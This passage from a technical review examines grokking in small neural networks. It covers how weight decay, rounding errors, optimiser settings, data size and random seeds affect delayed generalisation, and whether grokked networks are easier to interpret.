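| 0.0005 | never | 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.001 | never | 0 | 50% |

At a learning rate of 0.5, a time of 1,900 corresponds to 3,800 steps. Grokking occurs without weight decay because the noise can't remove the last tenth of the error, so the model has to strengthen the useful input to remove it. Weight decay lengthens the delay, the opposite of its effect in the geometric account. Values above about 0.00017 prevent the model from ever reaching 95 per cent.

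Weight decay does harm here because the model needs larger weights to use the useful input than to fit the data with noise. To reach θ = 1, u and v must both be about 10, which gives a squared norm of 200. The noise weights that fit the data have a squared norm of about 9. In the terms of Varma and colleagues, the generalising solution is less efficient, so weight decay favours the noise.

When there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise can fit every label exactly. No error then remains to strengthen the useful input, so the model doesn't generalise. Most networks that grok have far more weights than examples and can also fit their data exactly, so the result for zero decay may not carry over to them. The model is also given its useful feature and only has to amplify it, whereas a transformer learning modular addition has to construct its sines and cosines.

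### Why some runs without decay fail

The main evidence that weight decay is necessary comes from Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers took much longer to generalise with weaker decay and never generalised without some regulariser. Their main runs lasted 40,000 epochs.

A run that hasn't generalised may have stopped too early. In online discussions, some researchers have argued that tens of thousands of steps are too few, because a network without explicit regularisation might need a million or even ten million. Others have replied that 30,000 steps can be enough with small batches or a high learning rate, both of which act as a kind of regularisation. The transformer in Power and colleagues' opening example had no weight decay and took close to a million steps to generalise.

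Prieto and colleagues argue that rounding errors stop the learning, in which case longer runs won't help. To test this, they trained MLPs without weight decay on 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113, and counted the training examples whose loss rounded to exactly zero. On the larger training sets, test accuracy stopped rising when these examples became common. With 64-bit numbers in the softmax, the rounding began later and accuracy rose further, while with 16-bit numbers it began sooner and accuracy stayed lower. Setting the part of the gradient that rounding removes to zero stopped the improvement in much the same way.

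On 40 per cent of the table, higher precision wasn't enough. Prieto and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this change, called StableMax, the network generalised late without weight decay while its norm rose substantially. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because StableMax also changes the loss. Suppose the correct logit is 20 and the other 112 are all −20. The ordinary loss is zero in 32-bit arithmetic. StableMax gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.80, so the loss is 0.23 and training can still reduce it considerably.

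They also designed an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. In many networks, that part only scales up the logits. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached full test accuracy within 400 steps, with no plateau. In the plain gradient descent version, every step is perpendicular to the weights, so the norm can't fall. This is further evidence that generalisation doesn't require a falling norm.

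Squared error avoids the rounding problem because it penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. Prieto and colleagues think this is why Kumar's networks could generalise without weight decay. But in their tests, similar networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise without it, even with squared error. Neither rounding nor the lazy start explains that failure by itself.

### Instability and other regularisers

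Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. It fitted its training data by about step 300 and began to generalise after step 100,000. In between, the norm of its last layer went through repeated cycles, which they call slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm then levelled off. The features hardly changed while the norm was growing but changed quickly around the spikes, when test accuracy often jumped too.

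"The Slingshot Mechanism" traces the spikes to ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor. It proves that a simplified version of Adam converges on a bowl-shaped loss if the curvature is less than 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that limit is 0.00002, and on more sharply curved losses training can push the weights away from the minimum. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ raises the limit a thousandfold. With that setting, the spikes disappeared and the transformer didn't generalise within 500,000 steps.

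This may not show that instability can replace weight decay, because ε also affects the size of ordinary steps. Late in training, when gradients are much smaller than ε, multiplying ε by a thousand makes each step a thousand times smaller. The transformer may have failed because its weights had almost stopped changing. Slingshots also can't be the general cause of grokking, because plain gradient descent was enough for grokking in Kumar's experiments, and Thilak and colleagues never saw slingshots with it. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots let some networks keep learning when rounding errors would otherwise have stopped them completely.

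Other penalties can replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, an MLP learned addition modulo 97 from 40 per cent of the table with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Another MLP had a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is small for matrices that combine only a few simple patterns. Both networks generalised late, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay. Under the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose even after the network had generalised.

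The paper proves that a network trained with any suitable penalty of strength β first fits its data, then takes a time of order 1/(ηβ) to bring the penalty close to its minimum. Extra layers can sometimes replace the penalty. In linear models whose true solution was sparse or built from a few patterns, shallow versions needed an explicit penalty to generalise, but deeper ones did not because gradient descent already favoured such solutions. Weight decay is therefore optional in these tasks only if something else favours the right solution.

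### Output scale is a confounded test in transformers

Kumar and colleagues also tested their explanation on the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where lowering α to 0.15 removed the delay. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) dispute what that experiment measured.

With squared error and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by α multiplies the size of the early steps by about α². Kumar and colleagues compensate by dividing the learning rate by α². But the transformer uses cross-entropy and AdamW, which rescales the gradients and so cancels most of the effect of α. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore introduces the difference in step size that it was meant to remove. For α = 0.15, it makes the learning rate about 44 times larger. PyTorch multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the fraction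 of each weight that decay removes per step also becomes about 44 times larger. Either change would probably speed up generalisation.

When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001 for every output scale α, the trend reversed, and transformers with a larger α generalised sooner. They attribute this to the softmax, since larger logits make its probabilities more extreme.

They also measured how many independent directions the transformer's final internal representations used on the training examples. This number changed continuously throughout training, so they found no period in which the features were nearly fixed. Their transformers were already learning features while memorising, as the gradual growth of the rotation circuit also suggests.

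The length of the delay also depended on the architecture. Models generalised fastest with layer normalisation only on the MLP's inputs, apparently because this prevented the MLP from using the overall size of those inputs to memorise. With layer normalisation only on the inputs that determine the attention weights, models did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

These objections weaken the evidence from transformers but do not affect Kumar's experiments with squared error and plain gradient descent. Singh and colleagues tested only modular addition with AdamW, and features can change continuously while the useful ones still take a long time to form.

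### Weight decay as a cause of feature learning

The two views could be reconciled if features have to change after the network has fitted its data and weight decay keeps them changing. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive this in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* for networks trained on squared error with an L2 penalty.

As in the two-weight example, weight decay keeps the network from matching its targets exactly, even when every training answer is right. Consider one pattern in the targets, and let Λ be the strength of that pattern in the neural tangent kernel. If the features stay fixed, the share of the pattern that remains as error is

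Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where D is the number of layers in a plain network without bias terms, and λ is the decay relative to the scale of the loss. With two layers and λ = 0.01, the share is 0.2 per cent for a strong pattern with Λ = 10, but about 17 per cent for a weak one with Λ = 0.1. The largest relative errors are in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

This error then changes the features. For a network with one hidden layer, Pracher and colleagues reduce the process to

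dΛ/dt ≈ a × (remaining error) − 2λΛ

where a measures how strongly the error reinforces the pattern. The remaining error makes the network more sensitive to the pattern, while decay weakens the sensitivity. Both terms are proportional to λ when decay is weak, so the process takes a time of order 1/(ηλ). Test accuracy can still jump, because many unseen sums may cross from wrong to right at similar values of Λ.

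The same equation explains why decay can be too strong. The pattern's strength settles at

√(λ² + ay) − λ

where y is the size of the pattern in the targets. If ay = 1, this is 0.99 for λ = 0.01 but only 0.41 for λ = 1. If the unseen answers become correct only when Λ reaches 0.5, the network can't generalise once λ reaches 0.75.

Pracher and colleagues tracked the kernel of an MLP learning addition modulo 97 to check that features change after fitting. Periodic patterns in the kernel sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. Large sweeps of MLPs and small transformers also showed delays proportional to 1/(ηλ). Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that this timing can't establish feature learning, because linear models with fixed features show it too. The theory also assumes that a is positive, treats each pattern separately,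 and doesn't cover cross-entropy or AdamW.

At zero decay, the theory provides no lasting error to drive the features, but a network can still have temporary errors. With fixed features, the error in a pattern shrinks at a rate of Λ, so a pattern with Λ = 0.1 keeps its error 100 times as long as one with Λ = 10. This may be why Kumar's networks kept learning features after their training loss was already low. Gning and Dohmatob's model has an error that the noise can't remove, and StableMax keeps the loss from becoming negligible. All these cases fit the idea that late feature learning needs some remaining training error and that weight decay is one way to supply it, but nobody has tested this across all of them.

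### An experiment to separate the accounts

The accounts overlap. The switch that Lyu and colleagues proved is a move from lazy to rich training caused by weight decay. Boursier and colleagues also say that decay may trigger or speed up this move, which otherwise tends to come later and less sharply. The accounts disagree about what changes the network once it has fitted its data. Varma and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the lower norm of the generalising circuit. In the geometric account, the drift caused by decay changes the network, so the delay should grow without limit as decay approaches zero. If slow feature learning is enough on its own, the delay should instead level off at a finite length.

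Ungrokking is hard to explain by slow feature learning, which gives no reason for a network that already has the right features to return to memorising. The circuit efficiency account predicted that it would.

A direct test would be to train a network with squared error on a small share of the addition table and copy it three times as soon as it fits its training data. The first copy would continue training unchanged. The second would continue without weight decay for many times the usual delay. The third would keep weight decay, but its features would be frozen by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights. If drift alone is enough, the frozen copy should generalise. If feature learning is necessary and decay is optional, the frozen copy should fail and the copy without decay should succeed. If both fail, the features must change and decay must drive that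 change, as Pracher and colleagues propose.

Truong and colleagues have run part of this test. Their three transformers failed to generalise after the team switched off weight decay, but the loss was cross-entropy, so rounding errors may have stopped the learning. To separate feature learning from circuit efficiency, the task would also need a generalising solution with a larger norm than the memorising one, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model. Circuit efficiency would then favour memorising, while slow feature learning could still lead to late generalisation without weight decay.

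## How much weight decay, data and training the transition needs

Anyone training a network to generalise has to choose a decay strength, an amount of data and a stopping point. Late generalisation is only one possible result. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sorted training runs into four outcomes according to when accuracy passed 90 per cent.

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
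|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

The time limit affects how a run is classified. In Power and colleagues' division run, test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000, so the run would count as memorisation under these rules.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network made up of embeddings and a decoder that turns the sum of two embeddings into an answer, varying the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the network memorised the training data with little weight decay and failed to fit it with heavy weight decay. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced memorisation and those that produced comprehension, so they attribute the delay to badly chosen settings. In a transformer learning addition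 modulo 53, some weight decay on the decoder led to much earlier generalisation. Heavy dropout brought generalisation below 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

### How much data fixes the rule

The same study offers a reason why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks, which circuit efficiency leaves unexplained. Take ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, and suppose the training set contains 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both sums are 5. If the decoder gives different answers to different vectors, it can get both right only if

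E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃

where E₁ is the embedding of 1, and so on. Every such pair of training sums adds an equation. With enough equations, the only solution places the ten embeddings at equal steps along a line. The network can then answer sums it has never seen. If it has learned 6 + 8, for example, it also gets 5 + 9 right, because the two pairs of embeddings have the same total.

Liu and colleagues calculated that the equations usually become sufficient when the training set holds about 40 per cent of the sums, and trained networks changed behaviour at about the same point. Above that percentage, the number of steps needed is roughly 1/(ηr), where r is the rate at which the least constrained part of the embeddings settles. r is zero when the equations are insufficient and rises with more data. The calculation ignores how the decoder learns and matches the measured times only qualitatively.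 Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size is a different kind of threshold, which depends on the weight norms of two solutions.

Harder tasks can also have sharp thresholds in the amount of training data they need. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters and counted a run as successful if its test accuracy ever reached 70 per cent. One task, computing ab + cd modulo 10 from four digits, has 10,000 possible inputs. On this task, 4 of 10 runs succeeded with 2,000 training examples, and all 10 succeeded with 3,000. When the modulus was 8 instead, all 10 runs succeeded with 2,000 examples.

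The network generally needed more data when there were more possible answers, but there were exceptions. With 30 per cent of the inputs as training data, all 10 runs on ab + c succeeded modulo 6 and none did modulo 5. Ootani attributes this difference to 5 dividing evenly into 10, the number of possible input digits.

### Sweeps over weight decay

Ootani also varied weight decay on addition modulo 10, training on 80 of the 100 sums. The success rate was 20 per cent with no decay, 27 per cent at 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 1. The paper reports ten seeds for each setting, but a rate of 27 per cent is impossible with ten seeds. It matches another experiment in the paper at the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. Ten runs are also too few to distinguish 20 per cent from 27 per cent, so the sweep mainly shows that 0.1 worked far better than the other three values. It provides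 little evidence about delay, because test accuracy in these runs rose only shortly after training accuracy.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports longer delays. A two-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together from half of the input pairs, using AdamW at a learning rate η of 0.001. The times below are averages over three seeds, and the last column gives each time multiplied by ηλ.

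| Weight decay λ | Steps until addition generalised | ηλ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9.8 |

The product measures the total amount of decay. At a value of 9, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by a factor of about 8,000. The product hardly changes between decays of 0.1 and 0.5, so over that range the time is nearly inversely proportional to the decay, as the theoretical laws for the delay predict. The times fit a single smooth relationship below and above 0.3, although Xu describes a change of regime near that value. Raising the decay from 0.5 to 1 shortened the time by only 18 per cent.

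Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, looked for the lower and upper limits of useful weight decay. The main sweep had 210 runs, across 13 decay values, of a four-layer transformer with 0.82 million parameters trained on half of the addition table modulo 97. A fitted curve put the boundary between mostly failing and mostly succeeding at a decay of 0.0158, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.011 to 0.020. Between 0.1 and 2, about 90 to 100 per cent of runs generalised, and the time needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as decay increased. At a decay of 10, all the attention heads ended up with identical patterns and the network failed.

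The lower boundary can vary between experiments, even for the same network design. When Verma trained the same design for 10,000 epochs on four operations and pooled the results, the boundary was 0.0077. Weak decay mainly slows generalisation down, so the measured boundary depends partly on how long the network is trained.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on only 20 per cent of the table modulo 97. At a weight decay of 0.01, none of three runs generalised within 400,000 steps. At each higher value all three did, with average delays of about 203,000 steps at 0.1, 35,000 at 0.5, 44,000 at 1, 65,000 at 2 and 24,000 at 5. They call 5 the optimum, but when they ran five seeds each at 1 and 5, the average delay was 50,800 steps for both, so the apparent optimum was probably luck. Their data show no clear trend above 0.5.

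Nanda and colleagues also compared weight decays of 0.3, 1 and 3. They state that stronger decay speeds up grokking, but the epoch counts printed beside that statement seem to show the opposite, so their comparison can't establish whether it does. The other sweeps support the statement for decays up to about 0.5. Above that, grokking times kept falling in Verma's sweep but not in Manir and Rupa's.

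With too much weight decay, a network can't fit its training data. Manir and Rupa found that this limit was very close to the best setting in a four-layer MLP trained by gradient descent with momentum. The average delay fell from 220,000 steps at a decay of 0.0001 to 25,000 at 0.001, but at 0.002 no run reached 99 per cent training accuracy within 60,000 steps.

### Why a decay value means little on its own

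Manir and Rupa's best settings were 0.001 for the MLP and 5 for the transformer, and they conclude that the transformer needs 5,000 times as much decay. Most of this difference comes from the units. The fraction of a weight that decay removes per step is ηλ under AdamW, but about ηλ/(1 − β) for an L2 penalty with momentum β. If the MLP used the usual penalty form, the two fractions are

MLP: 0.03 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.0003

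Transformer: 0.001 × 5 = 0.005

The ratio is then about 17. At a decay of 1, where the transformer did equally well over five seeds, the ratio is only about 3. Some difference is expected even in these units, because decay acts against Adam's rescaled updates.

The number of steps matters too. Ootani's runs used a learning rate of 0.003 and lasted at most 7,500 steps. Over 7,500 steps, a decay of 0.01 would by itself shrink a weight by only a fifth. This may be why the results with that decay were so close to those with none. A decay of 0.1 would remove about 90 per cent of the weight, and a decay of 1 would halve it every 230 steps.

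Papers also differ in which weights they decay. Liu and colleagues did not decay their transformer's embeddings, whereas Song and Ye applied decay to every trainable parameter. A usable report of weight decay therefore needs to include the optimiser, learning rate, momentum, number of steps, list of decayed weights and form of the decay.

### Depth, architecture and size

Poorly matched settings can look like an effect of the network's design. In one comparison, Manir and Rupa trained five MLPs at each of three depths. Four generalised with two layers, none with four layers, and three with eight. The eight-layer MLPs also had residual connections (which add each block's input to its output), layer normalisation and twice the width. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilising features.

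But the four-layer networks had failed even to fit their training data, and depth alone wasn't what stopped them from generalising. In another experiment with twice the width, three times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five plain four-layer networks generalised, after an average delay of 45,600 steps.

The effect of the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, depended on the settings in the same way. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, and GELU is a smooth variant of it. Under the first settings, four-layer networks succeeded in two of five runs with ReLU and in none of five with GELU. Under the second settings, both succeeded in every run, and GELU was about four times faster.

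Transformers and MLPs had similar delays at first, 50,800 and 45,600 steps. After Manir and Rupa tuned the weight decay for each, the MLP's average delay fell to 26,800 steps, while the transformer's stayed at 50,800. They present the new ratio of 1.9 as the true gap between the architectures, but it is very uncertain because the transformer's delay had a standard deviation of 38,700 steps across five seeds.

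Verma repeated the search for a lower boundary in other architectures, with 70 runs of each. The boundary was a weight decay of 0.051 for an MLP, 0.037 for an LSTM (an older design that reads its input one item at a time) and 0.014 for Mamba, a newer design without attention. These networks differed in size as well as type, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of architecture. Among the transformers, at a decay of 1, the network with 0.82 million parameters generalised reliably, but one with 85 million collapsed by epoch 3,000. A setting tuned on a small model can therefore fail on a larger one.

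Song and Ye study the effect of size more systematically, by comparing the time a network takes to memorise with the time it takes to generalise. Doubling the number of parameters cut the time to generalise by slightly more than half, and over the range where grokking first appears it cut the time to memorise even more. Across ten primes, the size at which grokking began closely followed the size at which the two times crossed, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but was about 32 per cent smaller. This gap changed with the weight decay, the learning rate and the task, so anyone using the crossing point to predict where grokking begins has to calibrate the prediction first. The two sets of timing runs may take more compute than training the network itself.

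Song and Ye also did not require a long plateau for grokking. They counted a network size as grokking if all ten seeds showed any delay. When they retested 24 combinations of prime and size, the shortest delay in each was between 0 and 16 epochs. Their boundary therefore marks where memorising begins to come before generalising, and a network just beyond it may have almost no plateau.

### Variation between identical runs

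The random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, can matter as much as the settings. Five of Manir and Rupa's two-layer MLPs had the same settings and training set. Four generalised after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps.

Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks on addition modulo 10, with identical data and starting weights in each pair. The two networks differed only in whether the processor used one thread or four, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding. In 49 pairs, one network succeeded and the other failed. In one of those pairs, accuracy was 25 per cent with one thread and 100 per cent with four. The overall success rate hardly changed, at 74 of 300 against 81 of 300. Moving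 from a processor to a graphics card changed the outcome of 19 of 100 runs and again left the overall rate almost the same.

These runs used a tiny network on a tiny task, and rounding may matter less with larger networks and tasks. They still show that a single run can establish little. If the true success rate is 25 per cent, five runs will all fail about 24 per cent of the time. In Ootani's earlier runs, changing the number of threads appeared to lower the success rate from 95 to 55 per cent, but the effect disappeared in the paired comparison.

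### Training that goes on too long

A network that has generalised can lose that ability with further training on the same data. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They kept training a one-layer transformer on modular addition long after it generalised. Its average test accuracy fell from 97 per cent in the successful phase to 68 per cent later, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. They saw the same pattern in a small version of GPT-2 that learned to combine artificial facts, and in an MLP that classified handwritten digits.

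Only the MLP experiment tested the effect of weight decay. The MLP was trained on 1,000 images for 10 million steps, with starting weights eight times the usual size. Without weight decay, test accuracy fell substantially after about a million steps. Prakash and Martin report a much smaller drop with a weight decay of 0.01, but don't give its size. Both runs used an MLP to classify images, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers.

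Their study also proposes a warning sign that needs no test data. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, then compare its eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, with the range that random matrix theory predicts. In the modular addition transformer, no eigenvalues lay far outside this range before or during successful generalisation. After the decline, there were about five such outliers per matrix, and the MLP's first layer averaged 7.5 without weight decay and 2 with it. The outliers are not simply damage, because removing one often made no difference or lowered test accuracy further.

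Transformers can also lose accuracy late in training when weight decay is substantial. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four decay strengths. All five kept their accuracy at a decay of 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. In one run at a decay of 1, test accuracy fell to 46 per cent. Verma concludes that losses of accuracy concentrate at stronger decay, but 20 runs are too few to show this. If decay made no difference, any given group of five would have none of the four failures about 28 per cent of the time.

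These experiments suggest that moderate decay may protect against losing generalisation late in training, but nobody has compared zero, moderate and strong decay over equally long runs of the same transformer. Theories that predict a drift towards smaller weights don't obviously explain why a network would leave a solution it reached through that drift.

### What can be predicted before a run

The most useful quantity to calculate in advance is ηλ multiplied by the planned number of steps. If this product is far below 1, decay will have little effect during the run. In the transformers trained with AdamW, generalisation came when the product was about 10 for Nanda and colleagues and between 8 and 13 for Xu. For Manir and Rupa, who used a smaller share of the table, it came at about 54 when the decay was 1. Because of this variation, the product is an unreliable guide to when a new task or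 design will generalise. Once a few pilot runs have fixed its value for one setup, it gives a reasonable estimate of how changing the decay or learning rate will alter the time to generalisation, provided the decay stays well below the level that prevents fitting.

That upper limit has to be found by experiment. It was within a factor of two of the best setting for Manir and Rupa's MLP, and it depended on model size in Verma's transformers. The amount of data needed is also hard to calculate except in very simple tasks, because it depends on the structure of the answers as well as their number.

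Early measurements only partly predict how a particular seed will turn out. Verma trained a classifier to predict whether a network would generalise and keep its accuracy, based on its state at epoch 1,000. The inputs included the weight decay, the weight norm, the test accuracy and the similarity between attention heads. On 50 new runs at decay values it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Verma had set 0.85 in advance as the standard for a useful predictor. The practical alternative is to run several seeds, save the weights at intervals, keep the version that does best on held-out examples and use a separate set for the final test.

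## Whether late generalisation makes small networks easier to interpret

Nanda and colleagues could describe their transformer in a few lines of trigonometry after it had grokked under strong weight decay. This does not by itself show that the training made the network clearer, because a network that grokked may be clearer than one that only memorised but no clearer than one that generalised straight away. "Easier to interpret" also has several meanings, and a network can meet some of them without meeting the others.

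### Four measures

Circuit size is the number of neurons or weights a computation needs. Researchers usually estimate it by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network until accuracy falls below a chosen level. By this measure, the parity networks trained by Merrill and colleagues became much simpler when they generalised, because six or eight units could then reproduce their predictions.

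Sparsity in a known basis is a different measure. A basis is a set of simple patterns that add together to make any other pattern, such as the waves of the Fourier transform. A network is sparse in a basis if a few of these patterns account for most of its weights or activity. The measure only works if researchers know which basis to try. For example, multiplication modulo a prime looked disorderly until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent.

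Researchers can also judge an explanation by ablation, which means deleting parts of the network. If the explanation is right, deleting the parts it describes as essential should reduce performance far more than deleting the rest. More than one explanation can pass this test, as the dispute over S5 showed.

The measure closest to the everyday meaning of "easier to interpret" is how long a person needs to reach a correct explanation. Researchers sometimes say that a method saves work, but the studies discussed below did not measure this time.

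### Fewer parts, or an easier task

Late generalisation may make small networks easier to interpret because a rule has fewer parts to explain than a table of memorised cases. A full description of a lookup table for the roughly 3,800 training sums modulo 113 has to cover every sum, so it grows with the training set. The rotation algorithm can be described with one procedure and a handful of frequencies, however many sums the network was trained on. Weight decay should also help by removing weights that neither the table nor the algorithm uses.

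Sceptics can reply that this argument applies to generalisation whether it comes early or late. Modular addition has a neat solution that researchers knew how to look for, so a network that generalises without a delay should be just as easy to interpret as one that grokked.

The two positions agree about memorising networks but disagree about networks that perform equally well, so comparing equally good networks is more informative. The comparison involving memorising networks is also less one-sided than it sounds.

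### Memorising networks can be tidy too

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied memorisation in a network small enough to draw. Each input was a list of 10,000 features, about ten of which were active at a time. The network had to compress the list x into two numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network has only two numbers to represent 10,000 features. It can store more than two features by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition, but it still has to leave most features out.

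With a small training set, the network stored the training examples instead of the features. In a plot of the two-dimensional hidden space, T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the weights for individual features were scattered irregularly. With about 5,000 examples or more, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. At sizes in between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the test loss peaked.

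To follow this change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the hidden space each example has to itself:

D = |h|² / Σ (ĥ · hⱼ)²

In this formula, h is the example's hidden point, ĥ is the same point rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the training examples. For T points spaced evenly round a circle, D is 2/T, so each example gets 0.4 of a dimension when there are 5 examples and 0.1 when there are 20. D followed the 2/T formula in the networks with small training sets.

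Memorisation was therefore easy to describe once someone plotted the right quantity, because one sentence covers the layout for any number of examples. But predicting the network's output still requires the list of examples at the corners, and that list grows with the training set, as the optimists would expect. The generalising network is simple partly because it represents almost none of the features.

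These regimes come from different amounts of data, not from different stages of one run, so they are only loosely comparable to the periods before and after a plateau. Weight decay didn't seem to control them. In a comment published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn reports that changing the decay did not move the point where features took over. That point came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Jermyn replicated the three regimes, although features took over at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000.

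Results from transformers trained to count brackets are more mixed. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers with about 150,000 parameters on only 50 strings of opening and closing brackets. At each position, the networks had to report the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. With a weight decay of 1, they generalised between steps 600 and 1,400, but without weight decay they only memorised the training strings.

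The attention patterns of the generalising network are easy to understand. All four heads in its first layer spread their attention evenly over the brackets so far, which averages them. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and a closing one as −1, the string "(()(" has an average of 0.5, and multiplying by its length of four gives the depth, 2. The heads of the memorising network concentrate on particular positions, as a lookup table might.

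The memorising network's internal representations were easier to interpret with a linear probe, which predicts a known quantity from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Xu's probe explained 95 per cent of the variance in depth in the memorising network and 71 per cent in the generalising one. A probe with its own hidden layer explained 99 per cent in the generalising network, so the information was present but in a less direct form. The generalising network is therefore the clearer of the two when studied through attention patterns, but not when studied with linear probes.

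### Equal performance with and without a delay

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that generalise late with networks that generalise early. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units on 70 per cent of the addition table modulo 113. To control the delay, they multiplied the starting weights by a constant, keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. Large multipliers produced grokking. With multipliers below about 0.4, test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy, which they call steady learning. Every run reached 100 per cent accuracy.

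The study uses a lenient definition of grokking. A run counts if the gap between fitting and generalising is longer than the time it took to fit, so a network that fits at epoch 50 and generalises at epoch 101 has grokked. The study therefore compares runs with a noticeable delay to runs with a short one, and its delays are far smaller than the thousand-fold delays of the first experiments.

To compare what the networks had learned, Manning-Coe and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each hidden unit's weights and measured how concentrated the result was:

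IPR = Σ c⁴ / (Σ c²)²

The c's are the sizes of the unit's Fourier coefficients, and IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. It is 1 if a single coefficient has all the weight, 0.5 if the sine and cosine of one frequency share it equally, and 0.25 if the sines and cosines of two frequencies do. The average was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones. In both, a typical unit had its weight mainly on one frequency, as in the rotation circuit. The delay did not make the units clearer, and those in the steadily trained networks were, if anything, slightly cleaner.

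The comparison was repeated on a problem from physics. A small convolutional network was trained to classify 16-by-16 grids of black and white squares, produced by a standard model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. The best clue is the grid's energy, which rises with the number of neighbouring squares that differ in colour. In both groups, most units in the final hidden layer tracked the energy closely. In three of the grokked runs, however, many units instead tracked the balance between black and white, which is a less reliable clue. This did not happen in any of the steadily trained networks.

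The two groups differed more in how far they could be compressed. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer, a larger fraction each time, and recorded the test accuracy. If a is the accuracy averaged over all the fractions, the compressibility is

c = 1/(1 − a)

A network that stayed perfect until 80 per cent of its weights had been removed, and then got everything wrong, would have a compressibility of 5. The scale of the starting weights hardly affected compressibility in grokked networks, but in steadily trained networks smaller starting weights gave higher compressibility and a somewhat higher training loss.

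The most extreme case combined small starting weights with ten times the usual weight decay. These networks lost only 5 per cent of their accuracy when 95 per cent of their weights were deleted, and had a compressibility of 25. With starting weights twice as large and the same decay, a network needed 32 per cent of its weights, instead of 5 per cent, to stay at 95 per cent accuracy.

These networks have the smallest circuits in the study but are the least sparse in a known basis. Their average IPR was nearly ten times lower than usual, and the Fourier structure had almost disappeared. An IPR of 0.5 corresponds to two equal coefficients in a unit's weights, and an IPR of 0.05 to the equivalent of twenty. The tools that worked on Nanda's transformer would reveal little about such a network. It may have some other neat structure, but the paper doesn't identify one. The networks were also close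 to failing altogether, since 30 per cent more weight decay stopped them from learning.

Compressibility and frequency localisation also moved in opposite directions during training, so the networks were not easiest to interpret when they were most compressible. In the grokked runs, compressibility peaked just after the plateau, at 67 per cent above its final level, and then declined while the units became more specialised in single frequencies. The steadily trained runs had a similar peak, 50 per cent above the final level.

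The high compressibility seen with steady learning vanished when the batch size went from 64 to 200, so it isn't a general advantage of that kind of training. At the larger batch size, grokked and steadily trained networks also had similar frequency localisation. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that delayed generalisation has no practical benefit in these tasks and that, if the result holds more widely, it would be better to avoid grokking where possible.

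The study used the same weight decay on both sides of the comparison, so it can't show whether decay helps. It isolates the effect of the delay only approximately, because the starting scale can affect the final network in other ways. Compressibility also varied a good deal among the steadily trained networks, and delay can't explain that variation because none of them had one.

### How many neurons the same rule occupies

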